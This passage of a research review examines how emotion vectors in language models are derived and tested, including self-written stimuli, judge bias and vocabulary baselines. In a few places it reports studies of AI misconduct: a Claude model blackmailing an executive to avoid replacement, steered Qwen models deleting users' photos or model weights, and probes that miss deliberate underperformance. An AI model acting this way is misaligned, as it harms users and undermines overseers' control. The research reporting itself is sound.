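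The held-out test did not reveal this because the test dialogues came from the same source as the training dialogues. Holding out data shows whether a classifier has memorised individual examples, but not whether it relies on a habit that runs through all of them. Suppose that Claude, when told to write a character who is hiding anger, makes the character say "it's fine" in 80% of dialogues, and rarely uses the phrase otherwise. A classifier that learned only this phrase would catch about 80% of the hidden anger in both the training and test sets, but would be useless on documents by writers without the habit.

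A classifier could also rely on the emotion named in the preamble. Because a language model has access to earlier text, its activations may still contain information about that emotion several lines later. A classifier could detect this information even if the model had no emotional state, just as it could detect the name of a story's main character.

The neutral-topic dialogues help to separate these explanations. The researchers generated only the preamble and attached it to an existing conversation, so the character's lines could not contain traces of how Claude writes a hidden emotion. Accuracy fell to 38.6%, as one would expect if much of the success elsewhere came from the writing, although the abrupt change of topic could also have made the task harder. This accuracy is still far above chance and must come from the preamble in some way. The test cannot show whether it reflects a lasting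 state or only a remembered word.

Natural documents still seem a fair test, even though a probe for unexpressed emotion ought to respond to some passages that look calm. A working probe should have picked out calm passages in which someone had reason to be upset, and given them more than very low scores. Hollowell also shows that vectors can pass this test. The story-based vectors from the base model all scored clearly higher on their best natural passages than on ordinary text, though the margin for vague distress such as "troubled" or "hurt" was below 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.86 for "playful".

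The hidden-emotion dialogues led to another mismatch between label and content. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues of this kind to compute a vector for each concealed emotion, with 100 examples for each of 210 pairs of concealed and displayed emotions. In natural text, the vector for concealed anger responded to people saying things like "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be. When the researchers steered with the vector for concealed fear, a threatened character replied that he wasn't afraid of anything. They concluded that these vectors represent the *deflection* of an emotion and named them accordingly. The stimuli had varied both the concealed feeling and the act of concealing it, and the vectors captured mainly the concealment.

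None of this proves that Claude has no lasting emotional state. Sofroniew and colleagues think that such a state, if it exists, is either nonlinear, so that a simple probe would miss it, or implicit in the stored results that the model looks up from earlier tokens. They also question whether persistence is the right requirement. A brain has to maintain a state to use it later, whereas a model can retrieve the reason for an emotion whenever it becomes relevant. If they are right, the premise about persistence may be false for language models, but that wouldn't settle whether the models have something like emotions.

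### Whether the activity works like an emotion

The evidence for an effect on behaviour is stronger. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an AI at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

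This shows that a direction derived from stories about invented people can change what the assistant does. It doesn't show whether the assistant has become desperate or the model is writing the assistant as a desperate character. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the vectors are part of how the model simulates characters, but argue that this makes little practical difference, because the assistant is the character that carries out the tasks.

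Others doubt that the effects are broad enough to resemble emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with emotions in people and animals, which reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. Claude's vectors change its output without this kind of reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, similarly holds that the strongest evidence concerns "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

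The pain study tested more directly whether a state has the effects its name implies. An animal in pain will often work for relief, so Tagliabue and colleagues let steered models choose between two buttons. Qwen models steered or fine-tuned towards pain pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return. The researchers conclude that the pain direction mainly disrupts harm avoidance, and that the choices look less like attempts to escape the state.

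## What changes when the model under study writes the stimuli

The "desperate" vector that raised Claude's blackmail rate came from stories that Claude itself had written. Self-generated stimuli are cheap and plentiful, and they reflect what the model associates with each emotion. They also let the model's habits into the measurement by at least four routes:

- The writer's stereotype of an emotion defines the label. If a model associates sadness mainly with loneliness, its "sad" vector will largely be a vector for loneliness.
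- One prompt, sent thousands of times to one model, produces stock scenes and phrases.
- A model finds its own text unusually predictable, and may process it differently because it is its own.
- Researchers may ask the same model whether the stories convey the emotion, in which case a mistaken idea of the emotion can pass the check.

Some of these habits disappear when researchers subtract averages, and others do not.

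### Splitting an average activation into four parts

Suppose that several models write stories about the same emotions and that one model reads them all. Let $\mu_{w,e}$ be the reader's average activation for the stories by writer $w$ about emotion $e$. It is the sum of four parts:

$$\mu_{w,e} = g + s_w + c_e + i_{w,e}$$

Here $g$ is the general level, which all the stories share because they are all English prose. The style term $s_w$ is whatever writer $w$ does in every story, such as using long sentences. The concept term $c_e$ is what emotion $e$ adds regardless of the writer. The interaction $i_{w,e}$ is what writer $w$ does specifically for emotion $e$, such as giving frightened characters sweaty palms. By definition, $s_w$ averages to zero over the writers, $c_e$ over the emotions, and $i_{w,e}$ over either.

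The average over all the emotions by one writer is therefore $g + s_w$. Subtracting it gives the emotion vector

$$v_{w,e} = c_e + i_{w,e}.$$

The writer's style is gone, but the interaction is one of two terms that remain. A study with a single writer cannot separate them because it measures only their sum. Adding more stories by the same writer makes the estimate of that sum more precise but still does not separate the terms.

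In the following example, each activation is a pair of numbers. The first varies with the emotion and the second with the amount of bodily detail. Writer A uses a lot of bodily detail, especially in stories about fear. Writer B uses little, and least in stories about fear, where B conveys the emotion through dialogue.

| Writer | Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the writer's mean |
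|---|---|---|---|
| A | afraid | (9, 9) | (3, 2) |
| A | sad | (5, 6) | (−1, −1) |
| A | calm | (4, 6) | (−2, −1) |
| B | afraid | (7, 1) | (3, −2) |
| B | sad | (3, 4) | (−1, 1) |
| B | calm | (2, 4) | (−2, 1) |

The writers' means are (6, 7) and (4, 3), so A's stories contain much more bodily detail on average. The subtraction removes this difference, but the two fear vectors still point in different directions. A probe built from A's stories scores A's average fear story 3.6 above A's mean, but B's only 1.4 above B's mean. It would miss much of the fear in B's writing, although both writers conveyed fear equally strongly as measured by the first number.

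Averaging the two fear vectors gives (3, 0), which is the concept alone. The two writers' habits cancel completely here only because they are exact opposites. Habits that all the writers share don't cancel and end up in the concept term. Language models may well share habits, since they learn from much the same text.

### How much of a vector comes from the source

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much emotion vectors depend on where the stimuli come from. The study covered three models that accept both images and text, each with about eight billion parameters, and six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

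Their collection, Cross-Modal Emotion Stimuli (CMES), has seven sources. Three are sets of stories by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL is also one of the three models that process the stimuli. Two sources are collections of photographed faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB, and the other two contain computer-generated portraits and scenes. The researchers built six emotion vectors for every combination of model and source, in much the same way as Sofroniew and colleagues did.

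The choice of source affected what the vectors represented. One way to interpret a vector is to see which words it makes the model more likely to produce. In all three models, the "sad" vector from stories favoured words for loneliness, while the one from AffectNet photographs favoured words for crying and tears. The "surprise" vector from stories favoured "suddenly", a word storytellers use to introduce a surprise. These associations are reasonable for their sources, but the researchers would have given the story and photograph vectors the same label despite the differences.

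Xing and colleagues compared the sources more systematically using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA ranks the 15 pairs formed by six vectors from most to least similar, then correlates the rankings from two sets of vectors. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. The median correlation was 0.95 when two models processed the same source and 0.66 when one model processed two different sources. Changing the stimuli thus altered the arrangement of the emotions more than changing the model did.

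Much of this difference came from RAF-DB, whose median correlation with the other sources was 0.04. In Qwen3-VL, 8% of the 50 test photographs that scored highest on RAF-DB's "disgust" vector showed disgust, while 46% showed happiness and 44% a neutral face. The median among the other six sources was 0.75, still well below 0.95, but three of those six consist of pictures, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of changing only the writer.

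The three sets of stories are more informative about how the choice of writer affects the vectors. Within one model, vectors for the same emotion derived from two different writers' stories had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL belong to the same model family and wrote from the same prompt, but the vectors from their stories had a similarity of only 0.67 to 0.69.

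These figures allow a rough estimate of the interaction. Suppose that the interaction terms of two writers are equally long, and at right angles to the concept and to each other. The cosine similarity between their vectors is then

$$\cos = \frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2 + |i|^2}.$$

A cosine of 0.69 would mean that 31% of the vector's squared length comes from the writer, and a cosine of 0.60 would mean 40%. Some of this is sampling error, which should be small with 1,200 stories per emotion. But these percentages leave out any habits the writers share, because the estimate counts those as part of the concept.

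The source-specific part seems to matter less for steering. Xing and colleagues found a subspace that captures what the emotion vectors share across all the models and sources. They split each of Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into the part inside this subspace and the remainder, scaled both to the same length, and added each separately while the model processed a photograph and answered how the person felt. The shared part raised the log-probability of the matching emotion word by 5.39, compared with 4.96 for the whole vector and 1.00 for the remainder.

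A probe does not benefit in the same way. Its score is the projection onto the whole vector, so a text can score highly for fear just by matching the writer's habits. A successful steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that the same vector works well as a probe.

### Text that is familiar to its writer

A model's own text also differs from other text in how well the model can predict it. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gave probability $p_t$ to the token at position $t$ in a text of $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

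$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right).$$

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Models usually have low perplexity on their own output, because they generate it by picking tokens to which they assign high probability.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared Llama 3's perplexity on its own text and on text by others. For summaries of CNN articles, the median ratio of own to other perplexity was 0.53 for human writers, 0.81 for GPT-4, and 1.1 for the related Llama 2 13B. Llama 3's own summaries thus had about half the perplexity of human ones but slightly more than those by Llama 2 13B, so low perplexity partly reflects the model family.

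If a model's stories are equally predictable for every emotion, the effect of predictability is part of the style term, and the subtraction removes it. The effect remains in the vectors only if predictability varies with the emotion. For example, a chatbot trained to be cheerful might write about joy in familiar phrases and about despair in less familiar ones. The "joyful" vector would then partly represent familiar wording.

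#### A direction for authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in Llama 3's activations linked to recognising its own writing. They showed the model texts written by itself and by people, and asked who had written each one. They then chose 290 pairs of human and model texts that it had judged correctly, and subtracted the average activation for the human texts from the average for the model's own. Adding the resulting vector at a middle layer could make the model claim authorship of every text in a test, and subtracting it could make it deny authorship. When they removed the direction from the activations, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%.

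The texts that activated this direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. A signal of authorship may therefore vary with the emotion of the text, which could be a problem for emotion vectors. If Llama's happy stories activate the direction more than its grim ones do, the subtraction will leave part of the direction in the "happy" vector.

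Another, simpler explanation for the overlap is that chatbots generally write more cheerfully than people, so the difference between chatbot text and human text will include cheerfulness whether or not the model recognises its own writing. Either way, stories by a single chatbot make it hard to separate happiness from that chatbot's style. However, Ackerman and Panickssery did not use emotional stories, and the differences in activation they measured were small, so the effect on an emotion vector may be slight.

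Models are only modestly good at explicitly recognising their own text. Given one text at a time, Llama 3 correctly separated its own writing from human writing in 52% to 66% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Most of its apparent skill at telling its text from that of other AI models disappeared once Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed the texts to the same length. When models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) had to identify which of ten models had written a text, their accuracy was close to chance.

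Some recognition may also depend on conditions that are absent when a model reads its old stories. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can distinguish output they intended from words a researcher inserted by checking the text against their earlier internal activity. When Xing and colleagues recorded activations, they gave the model only the text of each story, without the instruction that had produced it, so the model had no record of an earlier intention to check the text against.

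Who wrote a text can affect a model's activations even when the model cannot identify the writer. The base version of Llama 3 recognised its own writing no better than chance, yet its own texts activated the authorship direction more than other texts did. Researchers have to compare activations across different writers and readers to detect such effects.

### Crossing writers with readers

In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each read both models' stories, which allows this comparison. If models produce better vectors when reading their own text, the matched pairs should agree with human ratings more closely than the mismatched ones. If story quality matters instead, one writer's stories should do better with both readers. The table gives the peak correlations the researchers name. Their layer-by-layer results include slightly higher arousal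 correlations for each model on its own stories, 0.21 for Apertus and 0.43 for Gemma, but these do not change the pattern.

| Reader | Dimension | Apertus's stories | Gemma's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | valence | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma | valence | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Apertus | arousal | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | arousal | 0.21 | 0.41 |

For valence, the matched and mismatched pairs both average 0.775. For arousal, the matched pairs average 0.29 and the mismatched pairs 0.33, so models did no better with their own stories on either measure. Which model wrote the stories did make a large difference to arousal. Gemma's stories average 0.43 across the two readers and Apertus's average 0.19. The arousal dimension for Apertus was much better with Gemma's stories than with its own.

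This points to something in the stories rather than a match between writer and reader. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of arousal, but they did not test this. Apertus's stories are also longer, averaging 215 words to Gemma's 144. Topic could play a part too. The Claude study paired every emotion with the same full range of topics, which was impossible here because the stories cover 100 topics and there are only nine stories per emotion.

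Taking the best layer for each pairing also makes valence look more robust than it is. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma, the depth that Sofroniew and colleagues used in Claude, the correlation with valence is only 0.02 for Apertus's stories and 0.10 for Gemma's. The valence result in Gemma therefore depends on the layer, even though it holds across writers in this study. The difference in arousal correlations between the two writers' stories is smaller at this depth but has the same direction in both readers, with averages of 0.24 for Gemma's stories and 0.12 for Apertus's.

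Xing and colleagues provide a second test, since they included stories written by Qwen3-VL partly to control for self-generation. The vectors from these stories matched human ratings about equally well in Qwen3-VL and the other two models. They correlated with valence ratings at 0.90 in Qwen3-VL and at 0.91 and 0.88 in the others. For arousal, the correlations were 0.78, 0.81 and 0.79, in the same order.

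The directions of the vectors also show no sign that Qwen3-VL processed its own stories in a special way. If it had, the vectors from those stories should differ more from the vectors from Gemini's stories in Qwen3-VL than in the other two models. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.61 in Qwen3-VL and 0.60 in each of the others. One of those models, InternVL3.5, is built on a Qwen3 language model and might share some of Qwen3-VL's responses to the text, but the other, Ministral-3, belongs to a different family.

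For arousal, the correlation with human ratings again depended heavily on which model wrote the stories. Averaged over the three readers, it was 0.80 for Qwen3-VL's stories, 0.55 for Gemini's and 0.28 for Qwen3-Max's. The exact values mean little because each correlation is based on only six emotions. But the readers differed by at most 0.07 for any one set of stories, while the writers' averages differed by as much as 0.52.

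Together, the two studies suggest that reading its own text has only a small special effect on a model. Stereotypes and stock scenes are a more serious problem, and they affect any reader. Having a different model read the stories, as Hollowell did, therefore solves only the smaller problem.

### When the writer also judges the stories

Researchers who cannot read 200,000 stories may use a model to check them. If that model also wrote the stories, it will check them against the same concept of the emotion it used to write them. A model that confuses disgust with contempt will write contemptuous characters when prompted for disgust, and then classify the stories as depicting disgust.

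Selecting stimuli by a model's judgement can also change the vectors. Xing and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the stimuli whose emotion Qwen3-VL had identified correctly, with equal numbers for each emotion. For the stories by Qwen3-Max, this raised the correlation with human arousal ratings from 0.25–0.30 to 0.77–0.83. For the stories by Qwen3-VL, it lowered the correlation from 0.78–0.81 to 0.59–0.66. The correlations for all three readers shifted in the same direction each time, although only one reader, Qwen3-VL, had judged the stimuli.

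Part of the fall may be due to sample size. Only 82 of the original 1,200 stories per emotion remained in the set filtered by Qwen3-VL, compared with 622 in Gemini's. The researchers cut the set for every emotion to the size of the smallest, so for at least one emotion, Qwen3-VL must have correctly identified the intended emotion in very few of its own stories.

For the AffectNet photographs, the researchers did control for sample size. In InternVL3.5, random subsets the same size as the filtered set averaged an arousal correlation of 0.03, compared with 0.63 for the filtered set. The higher correlation therefore came from the judge's selection, at least in this case. Filtering with a judge removes poor examples, but it also favours whatever that judge rates as typical.

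A judge may also be biased towards its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most models give higher ratings to text with low perplexity, whether or not they wrote it. On this account, a model prefers its own answers because they are predictable. But in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's preference between two answers in different languages had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with their difference in perplexity, which suggests that predictability is at most part of the explanation.

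*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own outputs and others' outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. For the outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on a programming test but only 1.03 on a medical one. On the programming test, it rose to 1.88 when the judge recognised the output as its own.

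An LLM judge's ratings may depend more on who it is told wrote an output than on who actually wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in unlabelled outputs after accounting for their quality and each judge's strictness. The judges also rated outputs with true and false authorship labels. In one set of ratings, outputs labelled "self" scored on average more than half a point higher than those labelled "other", while actual authorship made a difference of less than a tenth of a point. Outputs labelled "self" averaged 5.16 if the judge had produced them and 5.09 if it had not, and the corresponding averages for outputs labelled "other" were 4.60 and 4.52.

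None of these judges rated emotional stories, and preferring an answer is different from identifying a character's emotion. Still, the results suggest that a model is likely to answer more favourably when asked whether *its* story conveys fear than when asked the same about *a* story.

### The case for self-written stimuli

The case for self-written stimuli is strongest when researchers want to monitor the model's own output. A probe works best on text similar to what it was trained on, and the model's own writing should resemble its later output more closely than anyone else's does. Machine learning researchers call text generated by the model under study *on-policy* and text from any other source *off-policy*.

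In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes for deception. The off-policy data came from people or from leading commercial models. For the on-policy data, they had the model under study write a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same prompt, and used another model to verify the replies. They trained probes on each kind of data and applied them to both.

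Probes trained on off-policy replies transferred poorly to on-policy ones. At the settings that caught nearly all the lies, the probe for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model also flagged more than half of the truthful replies. The researchers conclude that a detector for on-policy text should also be trained on on-policy text.

But a model's own text is not better training data in general. The most accurate combination used off-policy data for both training and testing, probably because those replies were short and had fewer problems such as failures to follow instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on on-policy text also did badly on off-policy text. Accuracy depended on how closely the training text resembled the text to be monitored. The probes were ultimately meant to help train a more honest model, and at 70 billion parameters the four combinations led to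 similar rates of undetected deception.

Other studies suggest that self-written data are often unnecessary. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* trained probes to predict the behaviour of four reasoning models and found that fixed templates worked almost as well as the models' own replies. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a probe on one model's activations detected false statements in text written by other models. That study did not test whether a probe on the writer's own activations would do better, so it shows only that access to the writer isn't essential.

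Self-written text can also contain traces of the instruction that produced it. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that their on-policy replies are not strictly on-policy, because they had to prompt the model to lie. The same is true of a story about a frightened character written on request. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* shows how misleading such traces can be. It measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of a behaviour above a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes had an AUROC of 0.89 on ordinary test data where the text could reveal the behaviour, but only 0.51 on models trained to underperform deliberately without ever mentioning it.

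The argument from monitoring is weaker for emotion vectors than it first appears. Claude writes both the stories and its replies about programming or medicine, but the two belong to different genres, so a probe trained on fiction has to generalize to another genre whoever wrote the fiction. The assistant's own ordinary conversations would be a closer match for monitoring the assistant. If the aim is instead to detect emotion in users' messages, stories written by the model don't even have the advantage of a shared author.

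### Personal memories as stimuli in people

The nearest human equivalent of a self-written stimulus is a personal memory, where the participant decides what counts as frightening. Researchers make that choice when they use a film clip, but the clip may not frighten everyone who watches it.

*Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies that used autobiographical recall to induce moods. It describes recall as more effective than methods that don't draw on personal memories, such as guided imagery or simply listening to music. It attributes this to recall activating brain regions similar to those active during the original experience. Cues work better when they relate to the person's own life and contain more information about the event, because such cues lead to the memory faster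 and more directly.

Recalling a personal memory often has a strong effect on mood, but the effect is not always specific to the intended emotion. In one study, Benau and Atchley asked 31 people to think about a sad memory while a piece by Prokofiev played at half speed. Sadness rose by 1.25 standard deviations and happiness fell by 1.24. People whose sadness rose more also tended to show a larger rise in fear. A memory of a bereavement may contain fear, guilt and anger as well as sadness, and the researcher cannot remove these the way they could cut a scene from a film.

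Personal material does not guarantee a strong effect either. Cady and colleagues had 124 students choose songs tied to strong positive memories and then write about those memories. The students' average positive mood barely changed, from 2.74 to 2.78 on a five-point scale. Fernández-Pérez and colleagues could also include only nine of the 27 studies in the review in their statistical synthesis, because the procedures varied so much.

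When psychologists use personal memories to induce moods, they give up control over the stimuli in return for a stronger response. It is unclear whether researchers gain anything similar by using a model's own stories. A person's memory is powerful because the event happened to that person, whereas Claude's story about a man pawning his games console describes nothing in Claude's past. The crossed tests found no sign that models' own stories gave better vectors, but they measured agreement with human ratings and the directions of vectors, not the strength of a response.

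The loss of control over the stimuli is also more serious with a model than with human participants. When people recall frightening events, one may remember a dog and another a car crash, but such differences largely average out across participants. 1,200 stories about fear by a single model are closer to 1,200 memories from the same person, so the model's own tendencies are less likely to average out.

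## Is the probe reading vocabulary?

Critics have long suspected that some results of the Velten procedure come from semantic priming, in which one word or idea makes related ones easier to recall, rather than from mood. The same concern applies to probes on language models, because a text about fear contains many fear-related words, and a probe could respond to those words alone.

### Priming and mood in people

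The dispute in psychology is about mood-congruent memory, the tendency of people in a bad mood to remember more unpleasant words and events. In 1981, Gordon Bower proposed that moods are part of a person's network of associated ideas, so being sad makes sad memories easier to recall. But if a researcher induces the mood with sad sentences, the sentences might make those memories easier to recall even if the person doesn't feel sad.

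Varner and Ellis (1998), in *Cognitive activity and physiological arousal*, tested whether statements that don't change mood can bias memory in the same way as statements that do. They randomly assigned 40 students to four groups. Three groups each read 25 statements, one every 20 seconds. One group read depressing statements, another read neutral ones ("Ladybugs are good for the garden"), and the third read statements about writing a paper. Other students had composed this last set, and the researchers left out any that mentioned an emotion. The fourth group stepped on and off a low platform for five minutes. Everyone then studied a list of 20 words, ten negative and ten related to writing, and recalled as many as they could.

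| Induction | Depression score afterwards | Heart rate before and after | Words recalled more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressing statements | 11.5 | 68, 72 | negative |
| Statements about writing a paper | 6.2 | 73, 72 | writing |
| Exercise | 6.6 | 71, 99 | neither |
| Neutral statements | 7.1 | 75, 75 | neither |

The statements about writing didn't change the students' mood but did bias their recall, while exercise raised their heart rate without biasing recall. Varner and Ellis conclude that thoughts, not bodily arousal, produce mood-congruent memory. Priming is therefore a plausible explanation for the effect of the depressing statements too, but not an established one, because those statements also changed the students' mood.

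The groups were small, and a second experiment gave weaker results. This time 72 students learned the words before the induction. The depressed and writing groups again differed from each other in what they recalled, but neither differed reliably from the neutral group.

In *Mood and memory*, Perrig and Perrig (1988) told participants to behave as if they were depressed or happy while learning lists of positive, negative and neutral words, without inducing either mood. The participants showed the usual bias towards words that matched the mood they were acting out, and the bias was stronger in those who had predicted it. Perrig and Perrig attribute the result partly to what people know about moods. A language model has learned a lot about how sad people talk and what they dwell on, so it too could behave in a mood-congruent way without being in a mood.

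There is also evidence that mood matters. When people look at unpleasant pictures and imagine themselves in the scene, their mood worsens and the events they recall from their own lives are less pleasant. If they memorise the details of the same pictures instead, neither their mood nor their memories differ reliably from those of people who memorise pleasant pictures. But imagining a scene probably brings more sad ideas to mind than memorising its details does, so even this comparison doesn't fully separate mood from priming.

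### Stimuli without emotion words

Researchers who study language models have mostly dealt with the problem by removing the emotion words. For *Whether, Not Which*, the clinical psychologist Michael Keeman wrote 96 vignettes, 12 for each of eight emotions, without emotion words or descriptions of anyone's feelings. One vignette about grief describes a kitchen table set for two, an untouched plate, and a man's photograph next to a small urn. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, so grief can follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts describe similar situations with no emotional content.

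The study trained probes on the base and chat versions of two Llama models and one Gemma model. In all six, the probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000, where 1 is perfect.

Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder. On 80 crowdsourced texts that did contain emotion words, AUROC was 0.999 or 1.000 in every model. On the vignettes it ranged from 0.933 to 0.989, a drop of 1% to 7% that was largest in the smallest models. The study concludes that models detect whether a text is emotional without emotion words, but rely partly on such words to identify which emotion it is.

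Probes trained on one set of texts also worked on the other. Those trained on texts with emotion words had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, while those trained on the vignettes had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. The lower scores on the vignettes suggest that the first kind of probe had learned to use emotion words. However, one set came from many members of the public and the other from a single psychologist, so differences in style could also have contributed to the gap. In four of the six models, the activations grouped more by set than by emotion.

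Vividness doesn't explain why the probe separates the vignettes perfectly from neutral texts. The study ran the trained probe on 24 neutral narratives with as much sensory detail as the vignettes. The probe gave these narratives an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes.

The vocabulary check was much narrower. It compared the vignettes with a list of about 200 emotional, positive and negative words, and most vignettes contained no emotion words from the list. A vignette could pass this check and still contain a word like "urn", which is not an emotion word but strongly suggests grief.

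#### A larger set of matched pairs

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) expanded the collection to 480 texts: 192 main vignettes, 192 neutral counterparts, 48 vignettes of moderate intensity, and 48 vivid descriptions of things such as a lathe cutting brass. Each main vignette now has a counterpart with the same characters, objects and setting. In one pair, a father looks through the papers for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, the balance is zero and his brother has signed for six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the balance has grown by 4% and there are six automatic deposits. The two texts have 82 and 81 words.

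Keeman then ran three pieces of software on the texts. The first, a dictionary of positive and negative words, scored the emotional vignettes differently from the neutral texts, and chance would produce such a difference only about 2 times in 10 billion. None of the 441 strongly positive or negative words it found named an emotion. They included "death", "died", "wrong" and "approved", which Keeman calls situational vocabulary. The second, a dictionary that links words to particular emotions, found slightly fewer emotion-related words in the emotional vignettes than in the neutral texts.

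The third was a small neural network that sorts text into seven emotion categories. It scored the vignettes as more emotional than their counterparts, but classified only 5.2% of them as the intended emotion, below the 14.3% expected from random guessing. For texts that contained emotion words, the figure was 82.5%.

Keeman concludes that the emotion is in the situation and not in the vocabulary, but the results support only the weaker conclusion that it is not in the *emotion* vocabulary. The first dictionary could distinguish the two sets because words like "died" are more common in one of them. The remaining words may also carry information about which emotion is present, despite the classifier's failure. The classifier was trained on Reddit comments, where people often name their feelings, and may never have learned to use words like "withdrawal". A probe trained on the vignettes themselves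 could learn to use them.

Neither collection includes ratings by human readers. *Whether, Not Which* lists the lack of an independent panel as a limitation, and the success rates above 80% that it cites come from other researchers' vignettes. Among other mitigating points, it notes that the models detected the emotion almost perfectly, but this is the finding the vignettes were supposed to test. For the larger set, Keeman again wrote every text, judged the intensities personally and validated the set only with software. The grief vignettes may well convey grief to most people, but it is less clear that readers would label the vignettes for "vigilance" or "amazement" as intended.

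### How far averaged word vectors get

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much emotion can be recovered from ordinary vocabulary. The study used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it, and represented each story by the average of its words' vectors. Averaging discards word order, and fixed vectors ignore context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

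The stories came from a replication that used the prompt of Sofroniew and colleagues, including its rule against naming the emotion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote stories covering 12 emotions and 100 topics, and 709 remained after those that broke this rule were discarded. Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion in much the same way as the Claude study did, then tested the directions on 188 stories about 25 topics not used to build them.

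The table gives the ranges across three sets of word vectors, each trained on a different collection of text. "Story directions" come from averaging stories. Each "word direction" is the fixed vector for the emotion word minus the average of the vectors for the other eleven emotion words, so it uses no stories.

| Method | AUROC | Correct choice among 12 emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Story directions | 0.84 to 0.88 | 41% to 51% |
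| Word directions | 0.75 to 0.80 | 28% to 33% |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 8.3% |

Some of the success of the story directions may come from Qwen's writing habits, since Qwen also wrote the test stories. The word directions can't reflect those habits. They work because the words in Qwen's stories about an emotion also tend to appear near that emotion's name in news articles and on Wikipedia.

#### Why a ban on the word changes so little

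The effect of a ban follows from how averaging works. Let $x_w$ be the fixed vector for word $w$, and $d$ the direction for an emotion. A story with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ has the score

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{w_i}\right)\cdot d \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{w_i}\cdot d .$$

The story's score is therefore the average of its words' scores. Suppose that a story about grief has 100 words, that "grief" scores 3, and that the other 99 words, which include "urn", "funeral", "empty" and many neutral words, score 0.4 on average. The story scores 0.426. Removing "grief" lowers the score only to 0.400, so most of the signal remains.

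Barenholtz found the same pattern in text written by people, using Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. Averaged word vectors classified these comments with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form shrank the dataset by about a quarter but lowered AUROC by only about 0.01.

A ban on emotion words may even lead a writer to use more of the words that usually appear near them, because the writer has to show the emotion through circumstances. Barenholtz points to a published "desperate" story from the Claude study in which a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. None of these details names the emotion, but words for all of them often appear near "desperate" in other texts.

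A probe's success on stories like this one is therefore weak evidence that it responds to more than vocabulary. Success shows that the probe does not need the emotion word itself. But averaged word vectors also succeed on these stories, and they represent only the words in a story, not the situation it describes.

#### What the baseline leaves open

The result shows that vocabulary would be enough for much of a probe's success, but not that a language model relies on it. A person could sort these stories fairly well by scanning for words like "funeral", although most people would read them for the plot. Barenholtz's averages also put about half or more of the stories in the wrong category. Anthropic did not release Claude's stories, so the study could not compare the method with Claude's activations on the same texts.

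Word associations may also be part of an emotion concept rather than an alternative to it. A person's concept of grief presumably includes urns and funerals too. The objection that a probe only reads vocabulary has more force against claims that a model has understood a character's situation, because associated words alone don't show whether the character is a widow or an undertaker.

Barenholtz measured more directly what activations add to word vectors, but only for names of places and historical figures. Barenholtz fitted a linear map $B$ to predict the model's activations $A$ from the static vectors $S$, then trained a new probe on the remainder, $A - SB$. For the latitude and longitude of places, a probe on Llama-2-7B's full activations explained 88% of the variance, while a probe on the remainder explained 27% to 39%. The same calculation on emotional stories would show how well a probe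 can identify the emotion without the part of the activations that word vectors predict.

### Tests that keep the wording fixed

These findings fit what Sofroniew and colleagues expected of simple embeddings. Their argument that the vectors represent more than vocabulary relies on other tests, in which the words stay almost the same but the meaning changes.

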